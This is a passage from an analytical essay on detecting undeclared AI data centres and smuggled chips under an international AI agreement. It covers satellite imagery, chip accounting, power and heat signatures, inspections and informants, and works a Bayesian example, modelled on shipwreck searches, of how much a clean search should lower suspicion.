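Tracing individual chips is much slower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records. It found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. If the shipped chips cost the same as the universities' chips, the total is about 500 chips. C4ADS was mapping the routes and did not try to count every chip, but the gap between 500 and several hundred thousand shows that a paper trail may capture only a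 small share of them.

An agreement should track chips better than export controls do, since both governments would have auditors at the factories. But chips smuggled before it took effect would still be missing, and the people who moved them had good reason to leave false records.

### What satellites show

Epoch AI also runs the best-documented public effort to find AI data centres. It initially covered 13 sites, all in the United States (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86, which Epoch AI estimates held 44% of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*).

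The search usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as sources, and analysts then look for the site in satellite images. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of one county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their similarity to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found new sites by accident while looking for others.

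Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. About 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, such a mistake led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which the analysts recognised as impossible for its size.

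Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia shows what analysts can learn about a site in a foreign country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, after an official ceremony. The analysts inferred that the first building was running by June 2025 from blurred colours over the cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning. Construction had by then been visible from orbit for 20 months. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above some of the building's cooling towers. By August 2026 they estimated that the campus had 170 megawatts of computing power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

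This is a medium-sized site. Epoch AI puts it at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Since mid-2024 the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months. The biggest data centres are becoming easier to see, but a hidden one doesn't have to be that large.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of global AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. That figure can't serve as the probability of detecting a hidden site. Most owners of the covered sites had announced their projects, which made those sites easier to find than a secret one. But the analysts mostly choose sites by size and have not tried to find every small one. The global total is also uncertain because it comes from estimates of chip sales.

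The method has known weaknesses. Data centres under 100 megawatts attract less news and could together hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Construction permits, which reveal a great deal about American sites, are often unavailable elsewhere. Outsiders would also struggle to check the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain the analysis in detail and that a similar commercial model is private.

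One advantage of satellite images is that many are archived, so analysts who become suspicious of a building can look back at its construction. The towed hydrophones that passed Air France 447's wreck did not record the raw sound, so searchers could not re-examine it.

### Heat, electricity and sound

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, which is why *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed sites. But many factories are hot too, so a warm building is only a possible data centre. Epoch AI uses thermal images from drones mainly at sites it has already found, to see whether they are running.

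Grid records can show who is using a lot of power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the equipment for 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, which is too much to pass for an office building. Grid records would not reveal a site with its own generator, though, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity to run one. Computing power per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to the same source. At that rate, the same compute would need only about 32 megawatts after three years, and searchers would have to distinguish the site from many more ordinary electricity users.

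Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly one and a half times as much as a site built with H100s. A country limited to less efficient chips would need more power for the same amount of compute, which would make that compute harder to hide.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the fullest study of how well sensors would work at one kind of hiding place, the seabed. It covers heat, sound, and optical and radar images. The study found that natural variation in sea temperature would usually hide the heat from a working site, and that satellites could not see the site itself. Its transformers would hum, but a listening device would probably have to be within 20 kilometres to pick up the sound, inside the host country's territorial waters. Wind farms, pumping stations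 and ships' generators hum at the same frequencies. Searchers who heard a hum would have the same problem as the analysts of the French submarine's recordings in 2010, who had no good estimate of how often something harmless would produce the sound they had found.

Construction and maintenance would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and monitors can follow them. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where repairs are easier.

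They also point out that monitors would miss construction that finished before the agreement began or that looked like normal commercial work. Similarly, signs of digging do not reveal what an underground site is for.

### Inspectors and informants

An inspector inside a building can determine what it is, but someone has to choose the building first, so inspections are most useful at declared sites. Chips could be hidden at those sites too, in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). To find them, the paper proposes checking the building against its declared design and looking for items that should not be there, as nuclear inspectors do.

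Declared chips could also do undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose three technical checks for this: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. These checks can't find an undeclared site, but if a declared site's reported work explains only 70% of its electricity use, inspectors can ask about the rest. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get round the checks until researchers improve them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says verification in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort.

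Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work, which could each reveal a hidden site whatever its size or power supply. They rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence as highly feasible and ready in under a year, but that rating covers how soon the work could start and doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

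Baker and colleagues call their six approaches "largely independent". That seems true of a power meter and a whistleblower, but less true of the three approaches that rely on people. If a government gives a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched staff, no whistleblower comes forward, interviews reveal nothing and foreign agents find nobody to recruit. All three approaches would then fail for the same reason, so treating them as separate null results would overstate the evidence against a secret project.

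### Nobody has tested a detection probability

None of the proposals gives a tested probability of detecting an undeclared data centre or a measured time to find one. Teague and colleagues give detection ranges and temperature changes from rough calculations, but no probability that a search would succeed.

The nearest published figure comes from a supplement to Plan A, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. It estimates that if China started a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) for a secret project without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The model assumes that both governments act competently. The post describes the modelling as a best guess with substantial uncertainty and says that team members had different intuitions.

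The interval is also easy to misread because it is a share of the world's compute, while Alexander applies his 98.5% to each country's chips. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's. A small share can still be a large project. A commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Colossus 2 has now, and a reply adds that this is before accounting for detection. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare. Even if that is true, it is little evidence of how well searchers would find the other 1%, or a large site whose owner did not declare it.

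The International Atomic Energy Agency's standards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. That figure is a target, and it applies to material that inspectors can weigh and count. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) sets its model to match these standards, but also takes them to mean that about 10% of undeclared enrichment would go undetected. That claim is much harder to defend, because a secret plant has no accounts to check. Using 0.9 as the chance of detecting hidden data centres would have the same problem.

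Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to get. One team could choose a region where it knows every data centre from permits and electricity records, then ask analysts who have not seen those records to find the sites from satellite images alone. The share they found, broken down by size, would give a measured detection probability for openly built sites. The MH370 search tested its sonars in a similar way, on steel objects off Perth. Testing detection of deliberately hidden sites would require one team to hide something and another to look for it.

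### Maps, cells and scenarios

Most of the vocabulary of a wreck search carries over, though some terms become broader.

| Term | Search for a wreck | Search for undeclared compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prior map | Probability of each patch of seabed | Probability of each possible hiding place, and of there being nothing hidden |
| Cell | A grid square | A district, a building, or part of a declared site |
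| Scenario | How the ship or aircraft was lost | How an owner would hide the compute |
| One search | A pass with sonar | A set of satellite images, a chip count, an inspection or a round of interviews |
| Contact | An echo or a piece of metal | A hot building, a missing shipment or a tip |
| Probability outside the map | The wreck is beyond the area considered | The owner has used a method nobody considered |

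Scenarios matter even more here than in a search for a wreck, because different ways of hiding compute can leave almost no evidence in common. The searchers found Scorpion without knowing why it had sunk. The ratings below are judgements based on the sources above.

| Means of search | One large hidden site | Several small sites | Hidden work at a declared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Good if the records are honest | Same | Detects unreported chips, misses unreported work |
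| Satellite images | Good, especially during construction | Poor below 100 megawatts | Almost none |
| Electricity use | Good if the site uses the grid | Weak | Good with meters inside the site |
| Inspection | Good once there is an address | Same, but with more addresses | Good |
| Informants | Unknown; many people know | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps few people know |

A year of satellite images showing no undeclared site would therefore lower the weight of the first scenario and raise the weights of the other two, just as the Mizar's failed searches could have changed the weights of the nine accounts of the sinking. Planners who kept buying images because such images had worked well on large sites would learn less each year. Chip accounting covers the first two scenarios about equally well, but one set of false records could defeat it in both.

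### How a hidden site differs from a wreck

The Scorpion, Air France 447 and MH370 had certainly been lost, but an undeclared data centre may not exist. The probability map therefore needs an entry for "nothing to find", meaning that the suspected country is honest. The probability outside the map covers cheating of a kind nobody foresaw. No search can cover either possibility, so every search that finds nothing raises both probabilities in the same proportion.

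There may also be several sites, in which case finding one does not end the search. Suppose searchers are sure that exactly one site exists, and that it is equally likely to be in district A or district B. If they search A with a detection probability of 0.9 and find nothing, the probability that the site is in B rises from 50% to 91%. But if each district has an independent 50% chance of containing a site, the same search leaves B at 50%. The ordinary update rule assumes a single object, so analysts would have to apply it to whole arrangements, such as "a site in A only" or "sites in both". If chip accounts show that 50,000 chips are missing, those chips must be somewhere, so finding nothing in one district again makes the others more likely to contain them.

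Unlike a wreck on the seabed, a data centre can appear in a place that searchers have already checked. The largest AI sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Horinger's estimated computing power grew from 42 to 170 megawatts between June 2025 and August 2026. An operator can move chips into an existing building even faster. A map of hidden compute would therefore have to change over time, like the maps for drifting survivors, and a search that found nothing would count for less as time passed.

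The hardest difference from searching for a wreck is that the owner of undeclared compute can study the searchers' methods before choosing a hiding place. Where Air France 447 came to rest had nothing to do with where the listening ships would fail to detect it, but a government that knows which buildings satellites recognise will avoid building one like them. The average detection probability over all possible places is then a poor guide to whether a search would succeed, because the site is likely to be where detection is worst. Koopman's method of distributing search effort no longer applies, and the problem becomes one for game theory.

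Predictable searches do especially badly. Suppose a site could be in either of two districts, and inspectors can search one district each year, with a 90% chance of detecting the site if it is there. If the owner knows which district they will search, he can put the site in the other, and they have no chance of finding it. If they choose by tossing a coin, they have a 45% chance of finding it each year, whichever district it is in. Inspectors therefore have a reason to keep some of their choices random and secret, and to spend money on the places where their sensors are weakest.

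An owner's reaction to the search can also provide evidence. Teague and colleagues argue that a state that refused seabed sensors or underwater surveys, or closed off stretches of coast, would attract suspicion. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. As with any other contact, though, the weight of a refusal depends on how often an honest government would also refuse, and many would do so to protect military secrets.

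## How far a clean search should lower suspicion of undeclared compute

Suppose one party to an AI agreement suspects another of running a data centre it never declared. Analysts check a year of satellite images of the suspected country and find nothing. Their suspicion should fall, but how far depends on whether the images could have revealed the site and whether something has defeated the method altogether. The example below shows how to allow for both, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates for any real country.

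The question has to specify a size, because the probability that somebody holds a few undeclared chips would be near 100% on the day an agreement began, and no search could lower it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in documented cases of smuggling to China alone equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. The example therefore asks only about a single facility that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

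### One clean sweep, then several

Before any search, the analysts think there is a 20% chance that such a facility exists. They assign 70% of that chance to sites that a sweep of satellite images can detect, which are large buildings with cooling equipment outside. The other 30% goes to sites the sweep cannot detect, such as an underground site or a hall inside a working factory. The starting probabilities are therefore 0.14 for a detectable facility, 0.06 for an undetectable one and 0.80 for no facility.

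If the method works, a sweep has a 0.9 chance of finding a facility of the visible kind. There is a 0.2 chance that one shared cause makes every sweep by this method fail, such as the owner having learned which cooling units the analysts look for and put them indoors.

An analyst who overlooked both the unseen kinds and the shared cause would lower the facility's weight from 0.2 to 0.02, then divide by the new total of 0.82 to get a probability of 2.4%.

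With the shared cause included, a sweep misses a facility of the visible kind with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The weight of the visible kind falls to 0.14 × 0.28 = 0.039, while that of the unseen kinds stays at 0.06. The probability that a facility exists is then 0.099 / 0.899, or 11.0%, more than four times the naive figure.

The table continues the calculation through further clean searches. Here the SEP is the chance that the searches so far would have found the facility if there is one.

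| Searches so far | Visible kind | Unseen kinds | No facility | SEP | Probability of a facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.800 | 0% | 20% |
| One sweep | 0.039 | 0.060 | 0.800 | 50% | 11.0% |
| Three sweeps by the same method | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.800 | 56% | 9.9% |
| The same, plus a second method | 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.800 | 66% | 7.8% |
| The same, plus a search of the unseen kinds | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.800 | 81% | 4.5% |

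Two more sweeps by the same method lower the probability by only about one percentage point. An analyst who treated the three sweeps as independent and assumed that every site was visible would get 0.025%, about 400 times too low.

The second method in the table is as good as the first but fails for different reasons. Checking suppliers' records, as Baker and colleagues suggest, might be such a method. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so these records could reveal a site that image analysts had misread. An owner who hides the coolers indoors still has to buy them. But if both methods failed for the same reason, the probability would stay at 9.9%.

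Even a perfect search for the visible kind of site would leave the probability at 0.06 / 0.86, or 7.0%. Lowering it further requires searching for the unseen kinds. The last row assumes a search that would find such a site half the time, which may be optimistic.

The order of the searches matters if money runs out early. After the first clean sweep, a repeat would lower the probability from 11.0% to 10.0%, a second method to 8.1%, and the search of the unseen kinds to 8.0%. Here, a mediocre search of a new place lowers the probability more than another good search of the same place.

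### Where the probability goes

When a search for a wreck finds nothing, all the probability it removes from one place moves to others, because the wreck must be somewhere. If the facility in the example were certain to exist, one clean sweep would lower the probability that it is the visible kind from 70% to 40% and raise the probability that it is one of the unseen kinds from 30% to 60%.

When the facility may not exist, most of the probability removed by a clean search goes to "no facility". The first clean sweep lowers the probability of a visible kind of facility by 9.6 percentage points. The probability of no facility rises by 9.0 points, and that of the unseen kinds by only 0.7. An honest country therefore benefits from a clean search, which it could not do if everyone were already certain that it was hiding a facility.

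The possibility that no facility exists also removes most of a warning that the wreck searchers had. They knew there was a wreck, so repeated clean sweeps suggested that their method was failing. If the facility were certain to exist, one clean sweep would raise the chance that something had defeated the method from 20% to 40%, and three would raise it to 45%. In the example, one clean sweep raises it only to 22%, and three leave it below 23%. The rise is small because the analysts thought from the start that the country was probably honest, and an honest country produces a clean result whether or not the method works.

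The BEA knew that the wreck of Air France 447 existed, so when its sonar searches also failed, it reconsidered the beacon search. A monitoring agency that finds no hidden data centres year after year looks successful, and nobody has an obvious reason to ask whether its method works, so the agency has to test the method deliberately.

Missing chips would make the problem more like a wreck search, because the chips must be somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips could be scattered in small lots or idle in a warehouse, so a million missing chips would not prove that a hidden data centre exists.

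### Testing the method on known sites

Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of data centre detection much like the one the MH370 sonars had to pass off Perth. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognises data centres in satellite images and ran it on sites whose locations were known. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

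Cooling equipment explains the difference. At 10 megawatts a data centre usually needs large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of that size. At one megawatt it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, about 1/600 of the size at which detection from orbit seems dependable.

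Clymer's result makes 0.9 a reasonable detection probability for large, openly built sites, but the evidence is limited. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold rests on this one analysis. A test on known sites would have to detect about 29 in a row in the images to show, by itself, a detection probability above 0.9 at 95% confidence.

Testing on known sites can detect only some causes of failure. Suppose that half of the 0.2 chance of a shared failure comes from faults in the method, such as software that misreads a new type of cooling unit, and half from concealment by the owner. A successful test rules out the faults and reduces the chance of a shared failure to 0.11. The probability after one clean sweep is then 9.9% instead of 11.0%, so the test lowers it as much as two more sweeps would. The chance of concealment remains because nobody was trying to hide the test sites.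 Similarly, trials at sea showed that the hydrophones used in the Air France search worked, but not whether the beacons did.

Only a trial with deliberately disguised buildings could test how well a search finds concealed facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten say active concealment is under-investigated, and think hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

### Recording the ways a search could fail

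Analysts should write down what could cause a sweep to miss its target before they see the result. In the Air France search, Stone and colleagues decided how much to discount the aerial search only after it had failed, and so counted the failure twice. Analysts can avoid this by setting the probability beforehand, and they can still update it after later tests.

The search record should list the possible causes of a miss as well as its estimated probability. "The beacons may not have survived the impact" suggests something to check, and it shows that a second pass with the same hydrophone would not help. A general 20% allowance for error does neither. For data centres, the causes might be indoor cooling, an out-of-date list of candidate buildings, or analysts trained only on American designs. Listing them also shows whether a proposed second method could fail for the same reasons.

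### A share for what the map omits

The 2016 MH370 review left almost no probability for places outside its map. To avoid that mistake, the analysts in the example should split the 0.06 for unseen kinds into named entries and keep one entry for methods of hiding that nobody has thought of.

Evidence can help set the named entries. Teague and colleagues find that the seabed, one possible hiding place, would be hard to use. A training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts under water. Microsoft's two-year trial off Orkney drew 0.24 megawatts, and a partly submerged site at Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. Teague and colleagues judge such a project possible only for a rich state that would accept high costs and delays.

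The analysts might therefore give the seabed 0.005 of the 0.06. Searching every coast with a detection probability of 0.9 and finding nothing would then lower the figure left by the first sweep only from 11.0% to 10.6%. Sonar surveys of harbours might still be worthwhile for other reasons, but they would do little to reduce this suspicion.

No evidence can set the probability assigned to unknown methods. If it were 0.02, a perfect search of everything else that found nothing would still leave a 2.4% probability of undeclared compute (0.02 / 0.82), the same figure the naive analyst reaches after a single sweep.

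### Going back to discounted contacts

The Scorpion searchers lost months because they set aside the bent metal near the wreck and had no procedure for returning to it. A search for data centres would produce many such leads, including warm buildings, diverted shipments and rumours from contractors, and analysts would have to dismiss most of them.

One dismissed contact can undo much of the effect of clean searches. After all the searches in the table, the probability of a facility is 4.5%. If someone then re-examines a warm building that the analysts had dismissed, and decides that such a contact was three times as likely with a facility as without one, the probability rises to 12.4%, higher than after the first sweep. A visit to the building could settle the matter, so it would probably be a better use of money than a fourth sweep.

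The factor of three has to allow for how many buildings the analysts looked at. If they looked at thousands, a few buildings without undeclared compute will look odd, so one odd building is weak evidence.

Contacts can also go unexamined for political reasons. Some arms control treaties allow a state to demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, notes that states have historically not used this right against violators backed by a great power. It proposes a monitoring network in which anomalies in compute data would trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This seems sensible if somebody first measures how often honest data centres produce the same anomalies, because inspectors will soon start to ignore a trigger that gives false alarms every week.

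### What a report of a clean search should contain

*Theoretical Antineutrino Detection, Direction and Ranging at Long Distances* (2013) simulates a search for hidden reactors using antineutrinos, particles that every working reactor gives off. It concludes that a search can confirm that a reactor is present but can never rule out reactors of every power. A search that finds nothing can still limit how powerful a hidden reactor in each place could be. With 90% confidence, the simulated search could exclude reactors above 10 megawatts of heat near the detectors, but only those above 90 megawatts near the middle of the search area.

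A report on data centres could take the same form, mapping the largest facility that the search could have missed in each district. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly grade each detection method by the size of facility it can find, but they do not turn the grades into probabilities, so their paper does not show how much a clean search should lower suspicion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) limits its conclusions to what its access can support. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, it does not report that a state has no undeclared facilities if the state has accepted only the basic safeguards agreement, because that agreement gives the agency few ways to investigate a suspicion. States that also accept an additional protocol must let inspectors visit undeclared places, with some exceptions. Even so, the agency has no comprehensive process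 of its own for finding undeclared sites and depends on tips from intelligence agencies.

A report should also describe what nobody searched. The BEA's rating of the Air France beacon search did not account for the chance that the beacons were broken. Epoch AI is more open about the gaps in its map of data centres, warning in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news, rumour or database.

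In the example, a useful report after the first sweep might read: "The sweep found no facility above 10 megawatts. It had about a 72% chance of finding a facility of that size in an ordinary building, and no chance of finding one underground or inside a factory."

The report also needs a date, because the country could start a new hidden facility after the searches end. Suppose the probability is 4.5% after all the searches, and there is a 1% chance each year that the country starts one. Five years later, with no more searching, the probability would be about 9%. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors tracked every new chip from the factory, searchers would need to look for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. A clean result would then stay informative for much longer.

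### Guessed priors

Critics can fairly object that the 20% is a guess. But the searchers do not need to agree on it. If p is the reader's own prior probability that a facility exists, the probability after a clean search is

p × (1 − SEP) / (1 − p × SEP)

so the report can give the SEP and let each government supply p.

| Prior probability of a facility | Naive reading of one sweep | One sweep (SEP 50%) | All the searches (SEP 81%) |
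|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 16% |

A trusting government and a suspicious one still disagree after the same clean searches, but both can see how much those searches should have lowered their suspicion.

This answers only part of the objection, because the SEP also depends on guesses, namely the 70/30 split between visible and unseen kinds and the 0.2 chance of a shared failure. If the split were 30/70, the SEP after one sweep would be 22% instead of 50%. Welsh made the same point about the Air France map, which treated the scenario weights as certain.

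The same difficulty arose in earlier work on arms inspections. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) includes a model of an inspection that starts with whether the host country is cheating and then considers how, much like the example here. The model's figures for the measuring equipment come from experiments, but the paper describes some of the others as "somewhat arbitrarily selected". Analysts can at least try a range of values and report which ones change the conclusion. There have been no AI agreements, so there is no record of past cheating on them to narrow the range.

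The calculation also cannot determine how much remaining suspicion is acceptable. War on the Rocks describes nuclear test ban talks in which each side proposed a number. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks.

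### An owner who reacts

The 70/30 split doesn't account for the owner's incentive to avoid whatever the satellites can see. With a 30/70 split, one clean sweep would lower the probability of undeclared compute from 20% to only 16%. If the owner were certain to use a kind the satellites can't see, the sweep would leave the probability at 20%, and even the full set of searches would lower it only to 11%.

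One reply is that hiding a project constrains it. Building on the seabed would be slower and more expensive, and a site too small to stand out in satellite images would hold fewer chips. The search therefore limits the size of a hidden project even when it cannot find it, which matters if the agreement only needs to prevent large ones.

A search can also deter cheating without finding anything. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but not to be caught. The chance of detection multiplied by the harm from being caught can be enough to deter such an adversary. Suppose a government would lose twice as much from exposure as it would gain from a successful secret project. It would then expect to gain from cheating only if the chance of detection were below one in three.

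Deterrence depends on the hiding place with the lowest chance of detection. After three sweeps and the second method, the visible kind carries a 94% chance of detection, but the unseen kinds still carry none, so a determined cheater can use them safely. Searching the unseen kinds raises their chance of detection to 50%, above the one in three that would deter him. That search therefore affects the cheater's decision much more than the fall in suspicion from 7.8% to 4.5% suggests.

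This reply depends on the owner's estimate of the detection probability, which analysts do not know. A government will not be deterred if it wrongly believes its tunnels are undetectable, or if it does not expect punishment. AMC Insights worries about states with a powerful patron, which may have good reason to expect none. No published model of hidden data centres seems to settle how the split would shift once an owner had studied the search, so it is safest to report results for several splits, including the worst.

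### Suspicion that no search can remove

With the example's allowances for a failed method or an invisible site, analysts could check satellite images of an honest country for decades, and the probability of undeclared compute would never fall below 9.9%. An accuser could cite that figure every year. If those allowances are used to explain every clean result, the accusation starts to look unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible evidence could count against it.

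A clean search must lower suspicion if a find would have raised it. Before the first sweep, there is a 10% chance that it finds the facility, which would raise the probability that the facility exists to 100%, and a 90% chance that it finds nothing, which would lower it to 11.0%. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 20%, the starting value. Someone who says that a clean sweep would not change their mind is therefore implying that the sweep could not have found anything, and they should not have asked for it.

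Clean results also cannot raise suspicion in this model, although something equivalent can happen in software testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers how much confidence an assessor should gain when a safety system passes repeated tests that may not be independent. In one of its examples, a very long run of passes eventually undermines confidence that the system is reliable enough, presumably because it also suggests that the tests keep repeating each other. In another, the assessor starts out 70% confident that a reactor's protection system has no faults at all, and more passes can then never undermine confidence. The 80% starting probability of "no facility" has the same effect in the example here. Repeated clean sweeps lower the probability of a facility from 20% to 11.0%, 10.0% and 9.9%, and it levels off without rising.

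The accuser abuses the allowance if he changes it after each result. Suppose he sets the chance of a shared failure at 0.2 before the sweep and raises it to 0.9 when the sweep finds nothing. The probability of undeclared compute is then 19%, so the search has barely lowered suspicion. To prevent this, the parties could agree on the allowances before the search and change them only for reasons unrelated to the clean result, such as a failed test on a known site or the discovery of a new way to hide cooling equipment. The accuser should also have to state, in terms that can be tested, what evidence would lower the allowance, for example "We would halve it if your inspectors found ten disguised buildings in a trial."

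The accuser might still assign some probability to unknown methods of hiding compute, which no test can check. He can defend 0.02 or 0.05 equally well, and the accused country can disprove neither. Outside evidence helps a little. If interviews, defectors and old archives have never revealed an unforeseen method under similar agreements, the probability should be small, although a method that worked perfectly would not appear in those records.

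The parties can at least avoid setting a standard that nobody could meet. If they reserve 0.02 for unknown methods, a perfect search of everything else still leaves the probability at 2.4%. A rule that imposed sanctions above 2% would therefore punish every country with the same starting weights, including the honest ones. The threshold has to be above 2.4%, and the parties have to accept the remaining risk or limit it in another way, such as by capping the number of chips that could be missing.
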